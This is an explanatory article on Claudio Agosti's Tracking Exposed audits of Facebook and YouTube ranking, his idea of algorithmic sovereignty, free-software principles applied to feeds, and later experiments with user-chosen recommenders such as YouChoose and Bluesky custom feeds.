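# Claudio Agosti's case for algorithmic sovereignty and a user's choice of recommender

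## Who is Claudio Agosti, and what did he find wrong with ranked feeds?

Claudio Agosti is an Italian programmer and privacy activist. In 2016 he founded Tracking Exposed, a project that ran until 2023 and wrote free software (software that anyone may run, study, change and share) to record what Facebook, YouTube and other large platforms showed to different people. Agosti believes people should be able to inspect the programs that order their information, compare their results with someone else's, and choose a different program. He calls this algorithmic sovereignty, the right and capacity of people, individually and collectively, to decide how such programs treat them.

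Recommender systems select and order the posts, videos or products a person sees. Agosti usually says "personalization algorithm", meaning a recommender that adapts its ranking to data about each user.

### How a feed gets its order

Agosti first studied Facebook's News Feed. When someone opens the site, the posts eligible to appear are roughly those that their friends and followed pages have published lately. The recommender scores each post, and the feed lists them from highest score to lowest. Facebook keeps the formula secret, but in an October 2017 openDemocracy article, *Could populism be a side effect of the Personalized Algorithm?*, Agosti guessed that the score is "(probably) proportional" to the chance that the user will interact with the post. He called the process a "posts competition". *The Invisible Curation of Content* (Ávila, Ortiz Freuler and Fagan, 2018) quotes Facebook's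 estimate that more than 1,500 stories could appear each time a person logs in, of which the feed displays about 300.

Agosti gives the example of a reader who follows a Nobel prizewinner on Facebook. The laureate posts an essay of several dense paragraphs, and the posts Facebook could show the reader also include a picture of a puppy. Suppose the system estimates a 2% chance that the reader will react to the essay and a 10% chance for the puppy (the numbers are invented). It ranks the puppy first and may place the essay so far down that the reader stops scrolling before reaching it. Nobody deleted the essay, but the reader had asked for the laureate's posts by following the page, and had never told Facebook to put animals first. The system inferred that preference from earlier clicks.

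The puppy story shows the step Agosti objects to, where a prediction about behaviour replaces an instruction. One could object that clicks are also evidence of what people want, perhaps better evidence than what they say, and the story doesn't settle that.

### From network security to Tracking Exposed

Agosti taught himself to program. He left university in 1999 after a few months because he was learning more from his hacker crew online, according to *Facebook’s Algorithm Shapes Our Lives. This Hacker Wants to Find Out How*, Alexander Fanta's 2019 profile for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Italian hackers still know him as Vecna, after a villain in Dungeons & Dragons. In 2006 he joined HackingTeam, a company that sold surveillance software to law enforcement and, as leaked emails later revealed, worked for authoritarian governments including Saudi Arabia's. Agosti tested the networks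 of private Italian clients for weaknesses. He left not long after, and says he had no part in the deals with those governments. In 2008 he helped found the Hermes Center, a digital-rights association, where he worked on GlobaLeaks, a system for anonymous whistleblowing.

His attention then moved from states to companies. In *Tracking Exposed Evolution*, Agosti (2023) recalls that government surveillance was his main worry when he became a privacy activist in 2000, but that by the summer of 2016 he could no longer wait for platforms to fix themselves or for regulators to act. Volunteers did most of the early work, on small grants. In 2018 a European Research Council grant paid for an academic version, ALEX (Algorithms Exposed), at the University of Amsterdam. *YouTube Algorithm Exposed* (2019), by the university's data-activism research group DATACTIVE, introduces Agosti as a research associate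 and ALEX's software developer. The team added tools for YouTube, Pornhub and Amazon and trained about 250 researchers. It also tried suing platforms but gave up because lawsuits were too slow. By the time the lawyers had documented one violation, the platform had replaced it with another.

Tracking Exposed closed in early 2023, and by May its team had become AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits platforms' algorithms. Agosti wrote that he would personally continue with interoperability, which lets separate services work together, and with the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through shared protocols.

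He has kept to that plan. In *Data Liberation Experiments and the Politics of Platform Interoperability*, a November 2025 talk at the European University Institute, Agosti and Urbano Reviglio, a media-policy researcher there, argued for taking data out of large platforms against the platforms' wishes and putting it to other uses (Reviglio and Agosti, 2025). They attach conditions, including that no legitimate route exists and that the new host preserves authorship. They argue against relying on official export tools for practical reasons. Google will provide a zip file of someone's photos, but a person who moves those photos to a federated replacement for Instagram loses the dates, comments and descriptions. The talk focused on getting data out of platforms' control, and ranking was no longer the main concern.

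### A social policy that nobody debated

Agosti objects to who sets the rules for ranking, not to ranking itself. At the International Journalism Festival in Perugia in April 2017, he said "we do need algorithms" and compared them to the steps that turn ingredients into properly cooked pasta.

Four months later, at the Dutch hacker camp SHA2017, he made the objection political. In *The quest for algorithm diversity*, Agosti (2017) argues that because personalization algorithms affect society, we can treat them as "nothing less than social policies". He thinks a society should debate its policies openly, but engineers settle these "in a technical meeting intended to optimize revenues".

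In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful interactions" with friends and family over public content. The decision changed the news that a huge number of people saw, and outsiders had no say in it and few ways to check it. Agosti told Fanta that he could see the change in his volunteers' data, which had a new ratio of pictures to video and text and, by that summer, a wider range of sources.

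In *Analyze the Facebook algorithm and reclaim data sovereignty*, presented at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig in December 2018, Agosti asks, "Who else besides you can know what you need?" He says that because algorithms define people's priorities, people should regard them as an extension of their own will and be able to build and change them at any time. He admits that most people can't design an algorithm, so he proposes a community in which people share, compare and criticize them.

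These two arguments seem to call for different remedies. If ranking is a social policy, the natural remedy is a collective decision that binds everyone. If it is an extension of the will, each person should decide alone, and a public that voted for more news would have no right to impose that on anyone. Agosti wants both. In the openDemocracy article he writes that algorithms have a collective impact and "can only be addressed collectively", but he told Fanta that an individual, to be free, "should have full control over this logic". In practice, both approaches start with letting people see what the ranking does.

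### "Stupid tools, for smart users"

The Facebook browser extension, fbtrex, was that first step. While a volunteer scrolled, it copied only the public posts on the screen and sent them to the project. The volunteer could then look up how often each page or group had appeared. This is an example of data donation, in which volunteers give researchers a record of what a platform showed them, usually through a browser extension. By 2019, thousands of people had installed fbtrex.

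Agosti wanted users to examine their own "information diet" and compare it with a friend's. The comparison matters because a feed doesn't show what it leaves out. Two people who follow the same newspaper can discover that only one of them saw its story on a strike, which neither could have learned alone. The later YouTube extension formalized these exchanges. Tracking Exposed stored each volunteer's records under a pseudonym made of three random foods (such as pizza-broccoli-tangelo), and two people could agree to share selected records with each other and withdraw permission later. Agosti also hoped to let people explore a subject such as migration through the feeds of strangers with very different views. This was harder because even a public post has an expected audience, and he thought the project would have to anonymize anything it shared beyond that audience.

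He called these "stupid tools, for smart users". They show people plain data on their own usage and offer no answers. A clever tool that graded feeds for bias or prescribed a healthier mix would repeat the fault it was meant to expose, because it would need a lot of information about its user and would rely on hidden judgements. A stupid tool, however, doesn't help a user who doesn't look. Agosti accepted this, writing that no tool could pop a person's filter bubble (the narrowed view of the world that personalization may produce). Two project members, Umberto Boschi and Federico Sarchi, were less careful. In an essay for FEPS, a European centre-left think tank, they promised comparison and "ultimately to pop the bubble".

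Agosti first presented the project in September 2016, in a talk whose title, as Tracking Exposed lists it, described "algorithm reversing" as the current form of cyber resistance. By the Leipzig congress, he was telling audiences that reverse engineering was not the goal, because outsiders could not guess so many variables. He only wanted enough evidence to show that Facebook directed attention to serve its own ends. The experiments should be judged by that lower standard, which some of them barely meet.

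### The early experiments

Tracking Exposed's *Analysis & Publications* calls the first public trial, around the Dutch election of March 2017, partly a failure. Volunteers' profiles differed too much from one another, and the team faced a language barrier. For the French election that spring, Agosti and Raffaele Angus used test profiles, which are accounts that researchers create and control to see how a platform responds to set behaviour. Four accounts with no friends followed the same news sources and opened Facebook at the same moment, once an hour. Only their "likes" differed, but Facebook showed each account different posts.

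The experiment's design can't show that the likes caused the difference, because no two accounts had the same likes. The next experiment showed how much this matters.

The World Wide Web Foundation published the Argentine study in April 2018. Renata Ávila, Juan Ortiz Freuler and Craig Fagan wrote it, and Agosti's team supplied the tool and technical support. In December 2017 the researchers set up six profiles of 30-year-old women, who followed the same 22 pages: 20 news outlets and two politicians, Mauricio Macri and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. After a week, two profiles liked 30 of Macri's posts, two liked 30 of Kirchner's, and two stayed neutral. Even before the profiles liked any posts, roughly half the posts in one profile's feed were absent from another's. Similar accounts therefore get different feeds even without likes, so the differences among the four French feeds tell us very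 little about the effect of likes. Ávila and colleagues say they could not confirm that Facebook reacts to small signs of political interest. One profile that had liked Kirchner's posts saw fewer stories about the repression of protests, the opposite of what political profiling would predict.

Their main result was that the 22 pages published 11,603 posts and the six profiles together saw 2,071 of them, or 18%. The profile named Andrea saw 1,192, about 10%. Agosti gave Fanta a similar estimate for his own feed, saying that up to 80% of what his friends and pages produced never appeared.

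These figures mostly measure how far the profiles scrolled, rather than how much Facebook hides. In the first week each profile scrolled past about 45 posts three times a day, so it saw at most 135 a day, while the pages were publishing about a thousand. A strictly chronological feed would also have left most of them unseen. Ávila and colleagues note in a footnote that the share depends on how many pages a user follows and how long she scrolls, but people repeat the 18% figure without that caveat.

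The ranking did control which posts filled the available places, and the study's most disturbing result concerns that selection. The pages published 11 posts that mentioned femicide, in a country with a mass movement against it, and none appeared in any of the six feeds. Neither did any of the 10 posts with the word "raped". Of 20 posts mentioning homicide, six appeared. These numbers are small. If every post had the same 18% chance of appearing, all 11 femicide posts would be missing by luck about one time in nine. The absence of the rape posts makes luck less plausible, but the study's design can't show whether Facebook's system penalized the subject, readers reacted less to those posts, or there was some other cause.

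The Italian experiment of early 2018 was better built, because it had a baseline. Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018), in *Biases in the Facebook News Feed*, had six test profiles follow the same 30 pages, six from each of five political camps. Five profiles liked the pages of one camp each, and the sixth, the "undecided" one, liked none. The extension took 13 snapshots a day from 10 January to 6 March. The researchers then asked what share of the top position each page would hold in a feed that simply put the newest post first. In such a feed a page that publishes 10% of the posts holds the top place 10% of the time. Bias is the gap between that share and the measured one:

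$$b_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_{ij}}{\lambda_i} - \frac{\Lambda_j}{\Lambda}$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the rate at which posts from page $j$ reach the feed of profile $i$, $\Lambda_j$ is the rate at which page $j$ publishes, and $\lambda_i$ and $\Lambda$ are the sums of these rates over all pages. A page with 10% of the posts and 25% of the top places has a bias of +15 points.

Feeds mostly leaned the same way as their profiles, and the effect was strongest in the top position. The undecided profile matters most for Agosti's complaint, because Facebook gave it a set of priorities even though it had expressed no preference. Its feed strongly over-represented the Five Star Movement, with a pattern of bias close to that of the right-wing profile. The party's posts may simply have been popular, since it went on to win the most votes of any party.

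Hargreaves and colleagues used only one profile per political camp, so they could not separate the effect of political leaning from the variation found between identical accounts in Argentina. They planned to add bots with similar profiles. The accounts also had no friends, so their feeds lacked the friends' posts that made up a large part of real users' feeds. The experiment began in the same month that Facebook announced it would give friends more weight.

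Agosti later drew a bolder conclusion from the Italian data. The centre-left newspaper *La Repubblica* kept appearing in unexpected feeds, including the far-right profile's, and in his 2023 retrospective Agosti presents this as evidence that Facebook kept a secret list of credible news sources. He cites as confirmation *An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book by the reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, which describes internal quality scores for publishers. But the passage he quotes concerns an emergency change made the day after the 2020 American election. It makes his suspicion reasonable but doesn't establish why *La Repubblica* appeared in Italian feeds in 2018. The newspaper's ordinary popularity would explain that about as well.

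The YouTube study tested the platform's official data. YouTube offered researchers an API, a channel through which a program can request information, that listed the videos "related" to any given one. In July 2019 about a dozen students at an Amsterdam summer school opened the same video, "Gangnam Style", and compared that list with the suggestions on their own screens. Only 14 videos appeared in both, according to Tracking Exposed's *Quick tour on YouTube algorithm*. The students also played a cat compilation and a clip about a no-deal Brexit, first in a fresh browser and then in their own logged-in ones. For the Brexit clip, no suggestions were marked "Recommended for you" in the fresh browser, but almost half were in the logged-in ones.

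Over two days, the API test used one video and the other test used one of each kind. The write-up's claim that YouTube treats political videos differently therefore rests on a single political video. Its verdict that "YouTube can't be trusted" also goes well beyond the evidence, since a general list of related videos need not match anyone's personal suggestions. The narrower point, that researchers who rely on the official list are studying something viewers do not see, has held up better. Davide Beraldo, who helped devise ALEX's methods, was still making this point years later. In *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2025) observe that research on filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" still tends to use non-personalized recommendations.

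## What is algorithmic sovereignty, and what does it take from free software?

In July 2018 Agosti wrote a manifesto for his project, Tracking Exposed, with comments from eight other people. He did not yet use the word "sovereignty". The section on ranking is titled "Towards algorithmic diversity".

Agosti accepts that people need filters because they receive more posts than they can read, and he calls algorithms "the technological solution to the information overload". But he argues that a filter also sets priorities. The judgements built into it about what matters are often hidden, and they affect which issues people read about and how important they think those issues are. In his view, a person's priorities are her own, so the algorithm that applies them should count as "an extension of our will". He concludes that people should build and change their own algorithms, with help from a community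 that shares and improves them, and "not have to delegate this decision to a commercial entity". He repeated these proposals in Leipzig that December.

Agosti's argument depends most on the third premise, but he gives it little support. A newspaper's front page also affects what its readers think important, yet nobody calls it an extension of the reader's will. He could fairly reply, though he doesn't in the manifesto, that every buyer of a newspaper gets the same front page and can buy a rival tomorrow, whereas Facebook builds each person's feed from records of her own behaviour. On that reading, he objects to people being forced to let someone else rank what they see. Someone who is happy to let a friend, a newspaper or even Facebook rank the posts she sees loses nothing, provided she can stop.

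### One person's right and everyone's

By 2020 Agosti was using a new term, algorithmic sovereignty. *Thinking Outside the Black-Box*, which he wrote with Reviglio, defines it in two parts. The first is the individual's moral right to sole control over the algorithms in her own life. The second is a "right and capacity by citizens as well as democratic institutions" to decide how personalization works.

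These can conflict, as Agosti's earlier demands for personal and for collective control did. Reviglio and Agosti ask whether a state should override personal autonomy to protect it, but leave the question open.

They also place proposals on a range from weak to strong sovereignty. At the weak end, states negotiate technical conditions with platforms, and the companies keep their algorithms. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, sits near this end, although it imposes its conditions by statute. At the strong end, people own the algorithms in common. Both ends are collective, so it's unclear where an individual who picks her own ranking fits. By analogy with free software, she could belong at the strong end, because nobody can withdraw a free program from the public, and each user can still alter her own copy without asking anyone.

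Reviglio and Agosti name Denis Roio as the first to explore the idea of algorithmic sovereignty. Roio is a programmer who helped create Dyne.org, a community of hackers, activists and artists that develops free software. His doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Sovereignty* (Roio, 2018), proposes the term for the governance of an algorithm. *Algorithmic Sovereignty in DECODE* (Roio, 2019) narrows this to governance "by its own participants", and Roio prefers "participants" to "users". He models the idea on food sovereignty, the claim by Latin American smallholders that each nation has the right to maintain its own capacity to produce basic foods.

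Little of the thesis is about feeds. One of Roio's main cases is Devuan, an operating system that began when some users and developers of Debian, a version of Linux, objected to a new component and left with a copy of the code. Programmers call this a fork. Roio thinks Facebook's users can gain sovereignty only by forking the service or by winning regulation that opens its governance to them. He expects neither to succeed, and Reviglio and Agosti repeat that judgement.

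Algorithmic sovereignty is easy to confuse with three related terms. Data sovereignty is control over what data others collect about a person and how they use it. Digital sovereignty is broader. *Practicing Sovereignty* (Herlo, Irrgang and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to the control that states, companies and individuals have over information technology in general. Technological sovereignty usually means building alternatives to commercial or military technology, often with free software. Reviglio and Agosti treat algorithmic sovereignty as a part of technological sovereignty.

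People ask for different kinds of control over data and over algorithms. In 2020, 47 master's students each requested their personal data from one platform, such as Spotify or Tinder, kept a diary of the process and listed what they would need to have some agency. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* classifies their 159 requests. The most common request about data was to be able to delete it, while the most common request about what algorithms do with data was to be able to state one's own preferences, which the Nobel laureate's follower in Agosti's puppy story never got to do. The students were taking a course that dealt with data and privacy, so they probably cared more about these issues than most people would.

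### The four freedoms, applied to a feed

The verbs in Agosti's manifesto (build, change, share, improve) closely follow the definition of free software from the GNU Project, which Richard Stallman launched in 1983 to create a free operating system. The project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms, numbered from zero. A recommender that respected them would allow roughly the following.

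| Freedom | What it would mean for a feed |
|---|---|
| 0. Run the program as you wish, for any purpose | Order posts for the reader's purpose, such as catching up in ten minutes, even if the platform would like her to stay for an hour |
| 1. Study how it works and change it | Read how the program scores a post, then reduce the weight it puts on likely clicks |
| 2. Redistribute copies | Give the filter to a friend |
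| 3. Distribute modified versions | Publish a version adapted for nurses on night shifts, which other people can adapt again |

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, the form of a program that people write and edit. According to the GNU Project, the aim is for users to control the program "both individually and collectively". This eases the conflict in the 2020 definition, because one nurse can change her copy without a vote and without changing anyone else's. But it works less well for feeds than for word processors. If most people in a town filter out the union's page, the union loses its audience, even though each person had the right to do so.

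Freedom 1 also requires that the user be able to run her changed version in place of the original, a condition that large platforms don't meet. The GNU Project calls preventing this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder, and says it turns freedom 1 into "an empty pretense". Facebook's recommender runs on Facebook's servers, so a user who obtained a copy of its code and improved it would still see the same feed in the app.

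In the manifesto, Agosti writes that free software inspired his project but that the makers of "oppressive systems" had used it as a "trampoline". His examples are Apple's macOS, built on a BSD system, and Google's Android, built on Linux. He doesn't mention that BSD's licence lets a company close its own version, while Linux's copyleft licence requires anyone who passes the program on to pass on the freedoms too. Android's core therefore stayed free, and Google got its hold over phones through the apps and services on top. Claudio Guarnieri, a security researcher, makes a similar complaint about big technology companies in his chapter of the volume that Herlo and colleagues edited.

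Neither Apple nor Google was breaking the rules of free software. The GNU Project insists that free software "does not mean 'noncommercial'" and wants businesses to use it. Looking back in 2023, Agosti described free software as open source with "additional anticapitalist principles", which is closer to his own politics than to the GNU Project's definition. He was more convincing in 2018, when he concluded that activists needed new tactics because their main opponents were no longer sellers of proprietary software but "the monopolists of the social graph", the companies that hold the record of who is connected to whom.

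### What published code leaves out

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of its recommender's source code, which gave outsiders a chance to see how far the freedom to study goes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained its limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The code doesn't specify how to rank a tweet. Models learn that from records of how users responded to earlier tweets, and Twitter could not release the models or the records without violating users' privacy. The core of the ranking is a weighted sum:

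$$s = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimated probability that the user will respond to the tweet in way $k$, such as by liking or replying to it, and $w_k$ is the weight of that response. Tweets with a higher $s$ rank higher. Twitter adjusted the weights often and stored them elsewhere, so even they were not in the code and had to be published separately. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the weights made one reply worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the author of the post engaged with it.

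Someone who copied all this to run her own Twitter ranking would still lack the data, which Narayanan thinks matters much more than code. He writes that, in general, two models with different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than two with the same algorithm trained on different data. Her copy would also go out of date, because a model changes whenever the company retrains it, and Twitter had already changed the published weights once by the time Narayanan wrote.

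Her last problem is that the people she wants to hear from are still on Twitter. Debian's dissenters could take everything they needed with them because an operating system works on a single computer, but a copy of a social network is useless with nobody on it. Roio sees the same problem with Facebook, since few communities that leave it could attract enough people to thrive. He also argues in his thesis that openness and transparency are not enough, because algorithms govern people within a social and political setting that the source code doesn't explain.

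Twitter had also made its data harder to get by recently raising the price of research access to about $500,000 a year, as Solomon Messing of New York University pointed out in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* He added that features, parameters and data combine into a system that is "effectively different for everyone", so researchers would need to test it from outside even if Twitter released everything.

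X released new code in January 2026 for a system that ranks posts with a language model similar to its chatbot Grok. This time it withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, who studies alternative recommenders at the University of Graz, told Engadget that researchers lacked the model they needed to run the code. X's sister company xAI partly addressed this on 15 May by releasing a pre-trained model and a single program that finds candidate posts and ranks them, according to the notes to its *X algorithm* (2026). Bessi (2026) calls the model "mini" in a machine-learning newsletter. Outsiders can now run a version of the ranking on their own machines, though a small model may not order posts as the live feed does. They still can't use a modified version in their own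 X accounts.

### Moving the filter to the reader's device

Reviglio and Agosti would solve that last problem by separating the filter from the platform. They describe the design most plainly in a draft excerpt of their article, Tracking Exposed's *Algorithmic Sovereignty in Theory*. The platform would send posts to the reader's device as machine-readable data, unfiltered and in chronological order, and a program on the device would select and rank them. This client-side filtering removes the obstacle of tivoization because the reader can replace a program that runs on her own phone.

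They also expect it to protect privacy, since nobody but the reader would know "what was watched and for how long". That seems right for text, because if the phone downloads every eligible post, the platform can't tell which ones she reads. Video files are too large to download in bulk, so the phone would have to request each one, and the platform would at least learn what she asked for.

A drawback of this design is that a filter on a single phone has less data than a platform, which predicts one person's clicks partly from those of millions of others. Unless people pool their records, the filter would have to rely on simpler signals, such as what the reader says she wants. Reviglio and Agosti also call a platform that works this way "effectively neutral", which overstates the neutrality of chronological order, because it favours whoever posts most. The bias matters less here than it would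 in a finished feed, because the reader's filter can correct for it.

They want the filters to be "stateless and idempotent", which they explain as returning the same result when run twice. (Programmers would usually call that deterministic. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) This requirement makes auditing possible. If a filter could order the same posts differently under the same settings, an auditor who changed a setting couldn't tell whether her change or something inside the filter had caused a different order.

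Reviglio and Agosti criticize neural networks for this, saying the networks "keep updating their internal state". That is only partly right. A network changes when its owner retrains it, but a saved copy can give the same scores every time. Their better argument for simple filters is that people can explain, teach and judge them more easily.

The remaining requirement is a label showing "natural metrics", which are plain measures of what a feed delivered: the proportions of photos, video and text, the number of posts, the sources, and the time spent. The device would collect these and show them to the reader. Reviglio and Agosti compare them to the ingredients, allergens and calories on food packaging, and suggest that democratic institutions and technical bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium should help negotiate what a label must list. Because a label describes a filter's output,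 a reader could use it to compare two filters without understanding their code. However, labels have the same limit as Agosti's "stupid tools". A count of sources and minutes would not have revealed the missing femicide posts in Argentina.

The two authors knew their proposal was ambitious, and their draft offers a "more realistic" alternative in which platforms disclose the experiments they run on users and an independent board approves those experiments in advance. They also concede that people who can't use such filters may keep the defaults.

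### Four posts and three formulas

An invented example shows what inspecting, comparing and choosing would each give a reader. She follows the Nobel laureate, an animal page, the local newspaper and a neighbourhood group. Each has published one post, and she will read only two before putting her phone down. She has also given each page a mark out of ten for how much she wants to hear from it. Three formulas score the posts:

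- Engagement: $E = L + 27R$, where $L$ and $R$ are the estimated chances, in per cent, that she will like the post or reply to it. The 27 is Twitter's ratio from 2023.
- Newest first: $N = 24 - h$, where $h$ is the post's age in hours.
- Her own: $O = M - 0.1h$, where $M$ is her mark for the page.

| Post | $L$ | $R$ | $h$ | $M$ | $E$ | $N$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate's essay | 2 | 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 7.4 (4th) | 15 (4th) | 8.1 (1st) |
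| Puppy picture | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 23.5 (2nd) | 19 (2nd) | 3.5 (3rd) |
| Report on a strike | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 13.8 (3rd) | 22 (1st) | 6.8 (2nd) |
| Quarrel about parking | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 55 (1st) | 17 (3rd) | 0.3 (4th) |

The platform uses the engagement formula, so she sees the quarrel and the puppy. If she can inspect the formula, she learns why the quarrel came first. The system estimates only a 2% chance that she will reply to it, but the weight of 27 makes that chance worth 54 of the quarrel's 55 points. Inspecting the formula doesn't change her feed, and she has to trust the 2% estimate because it comes from a model she can't examine.

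Next she runs the newest-first formula on the same four posts, and the strike report comes first. She now knows that the report was available and newer than everything she saw. She could not have learned this by reading the engagement formula, because a formula doesn't list the posts it ranks low. She still can't tell from the comparison which order is better, and newest-first also puts the essay last.

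With her own formula, she gets the essay and the strike report whenever she opens the app. She can also give the formula to a friend, who fills in different marks. But she must now make decisions that the platform used to make for her. If she raises the penalty for age from 0.1 to 1 point an hour, the strike report moves above the essay. She must also revise her marks as her interests change, and Reviglio and Agosti accept that no algorithm fits a person permanently.

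### Explainable, adjustable, accountable, avoidable

When Agosti closed Tracking Exposed in May 2023, he summed up his demands by writing that the algorithms we need are explainable, adjustable, accountable and avoidable. He didn't define these terms, but "explainable" and "adjustable" roughly match the freedom to study a program and change it. "Avoidable" also has a counterpart, since the GNU Project counts not running a program as part of freedom 0. "Accountable" brings in the collective side, because it implies that somebody can make the company answer for what its algorithm does.

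The freedom to copy and share and common ownership are both missing from this list. A company could keep its ranking code secret and still meet all four criteria, as long as it explained the ranking, let people adjust it or turn it off, and answered to an outside auditor. The list is therefore closer to weak sovereignty than to strong. That suited its purpose, because Agosti meant these principles to be the foundation for AI Forensics, which left others to build alternatives.

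## Can people replace a platform's ranking, and would it serve them?

Tracking Exposed built one alternative before it closed, a browser extension called YouChoose that put other people's recommendations on YouTube's own page. The team made it in 2021 with money from the EU's Next Generation Internet programme. Tracking Exposed says that with this project it moved from showing why algorithms matter to giving people back control.

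### YouChoose

A hypothetical baker who makes videos about bread opens YouChoose's dashboard, picks one of her videos and adds links to whatever she thinks viewers should see next, perhaps a competitor's video or an article on another site. The project's server, which was developed from its earlier YouTube research tool, stores her list. When a viewer with the YouChoose extension opens that video, YouTube sends its usual page and suggestions. The extension reads the page, fetches the baker's list from the server and rewrites the page to show it. The viewer can also switch between sets of recommendations.

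Despite the name YouChoose, video creators do most of the choosing. Agosti calls it "transparently governed by content creators", and creators have an obvious interest in recommending themselves. Viewers can refuse the list but don't set its order. An early plan gave them more say. *YouChoose*, the project's entry from its funding programme, NGI, describes buttons for marking videos as clickbait or as "time well spent", and a model that would learn from those marks to rate new videos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wrote that YouChoose drew on many services according to the user's own criteria, but this describes the ambition better than the product. The Firefox listing offers creators' suggestions and describes other models as "coming soon", and the last update came in November 2022.

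Cory Doctorow, a writer who works with the foundation, praised the project as adversarial interoperability, which means making a tool work with a service without permission from the company that runs it. In *Configurability for Me, But Not For Thee*, a February 2023 post on his blog Pluralistic, he argues that platforms can change their rankings, fees and pay instantly, while the people who depend on them can change nothing in return. He wants to restore users' right to reconfigure the services they use, as millions already do with ad-blockers. He sees the obstacle as mostly legal, because companies use intellectual property law against such tools, including ones that would reorder a Facebook feed to put friends first. EFF adds that a creator can work on a video for weeks and lose the rent money because the algorithm didn't show it even to her subscribers.

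Few people used YouChoose. GNUzilla (2021), a catalogue of free browser add-ons, lists 223 average daily users and 10 downloads a week. These figures are a snapshot and cover only Firefox, though YouChoose also ran on Chrome. Agosti explained in 2023 that his team was good at development and research, not marketing, and had realized that getting the tool to users would be an enormous job. They kept it as a proof of concept, though he still hoped it would grow into a marketplace of algorithms. We can't tell from these figures whether people dislike choosing a recommender, because hardly anyone can have heard of YouChoose.

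Agosti also wrote that researchers from Berkeley and MIT were relying on YouChoose for an experiment with several hundred participants, and that he expected a paper by the end of 2023. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* probably describes this study. For three months, 500 American YouTube users would either keep their normal recommendations or have some of them replaced with the generic ones that a logged-out visitor gets. But neither the abstract nor the study's website, MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment*, mentions YouChoose, and the study's extension is called Algorithmic Personalization Project. The researchers don't appear to have published any results. Any results would concern the effects of personalization rather than of choosing a recommender, since the participants didn't choose theirs.

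### Replacing feeds for thousands of people

Other researchers have since used the same technique on a larger scale. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how an extension can intercept a feed's data and reorder the posts before the user sees them, without the platform's help.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, altered people's X feeds in the summer of 2024. The 1,256 participants took part for ten days, and those in the treatment groups had altered feeds for the last seven. A language model flagged political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. One group saw far fewer of these posts and another saw more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than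 its control group, and the second ended up about 2.5 degrees colder than its own. Neither change had a significant effect on how much people used X.

In a longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal feeds or to one of five replacement rankers for six months around the 2024 American election. Taken together, the replacements narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. People spent roughly 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 19 more on X.

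So replacing a feed is technically possible, at least on a desktop computer. These extensions could not change the phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. They also have to work mainly with the posts a platform sends. To show people more hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to add some from other participants' feeds.

Neither limit applies if the platform cooperates, as the social network Bluesky does. Since 2023 it has let anyone publish a "custom feed", and Agosti saw it as close in philosophy to YouChoose. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed operator's server, which returns a ranked list of posts, as *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains. Paper Skygest is itself a custom feed that shows posts about academic papers from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

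In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 of the people who make them. They regard Bluesky as the first large-scale case of "middleware", services from outside providers that sit between a platform and its users. Their study is the best available evidence on what happens when a platform lets users choose their ranking.

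### Do people want to choose?

No published paper seems to criticize Reviglio and Agosti's 2020 article directly, and the works that cite it tend to do so in passing. One example is SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a talk about an experiment in which half of 700 users turned personalization off. It mentions the article only as a sign of growing scrutiny. Most of the objections therefore come from people discussing user-chosen ranking in general, though two come from Reviglio and Agosti themselves.

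They concede that some people may keep the defaults, and they also think that even users who get more control are unlikely to use it. They cite a 2018 Pew survey in which only 36% of Facebook users had ever deliberately tried to influence their feed.

One reply is to make choosing easier. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, wants Facebook to let users switch off particular kinds of data and change the weight of each reaction. In The Markup's *Shopping for an Algorithm* (2022), he suggests presets such as "news junkie" or "friends and family", similar to a television's picture settings, for people who don't want to adjust anything. He was defending his own proposal, not Agosti's. His interviewer, Julia Angwin, would have preferred something simpler, a menu of recommenders that included one with no hate. YouTube kept recommending misogynist and anti-immigrant videos to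 her 14-year-old son, and she kept pressing "Don't recommend channel".

Her experience suggests that people also leave controls alone because the controls don't do much. The non-profit Mozilla tested YouTube's controls in a randomized trial in 2022, using data donated by 22,722 people, and titled its report *Meager and inadequate*. "Don't recommend channel" may stop one channel, but Mozilla points out that similar channels can still appear. The participants had installed an extension for reporting regrettable videos, so they were probably unhappier with YouTube than most people. Still, people's neglect of weak controls doesn't show that they would ignore strong ones.

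Bluesky gives users much stronger control, and they can adopt a ready-made feed without any skill. Even so, 39,233 of the 88,302 custom feeds had no likes, the median for the rest was three, and only 121 had more than a thousand. The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total. Bluesky (2026) reports 41.41 million users at the end of 2025, so at most about 3% of them had liked a custom feed.

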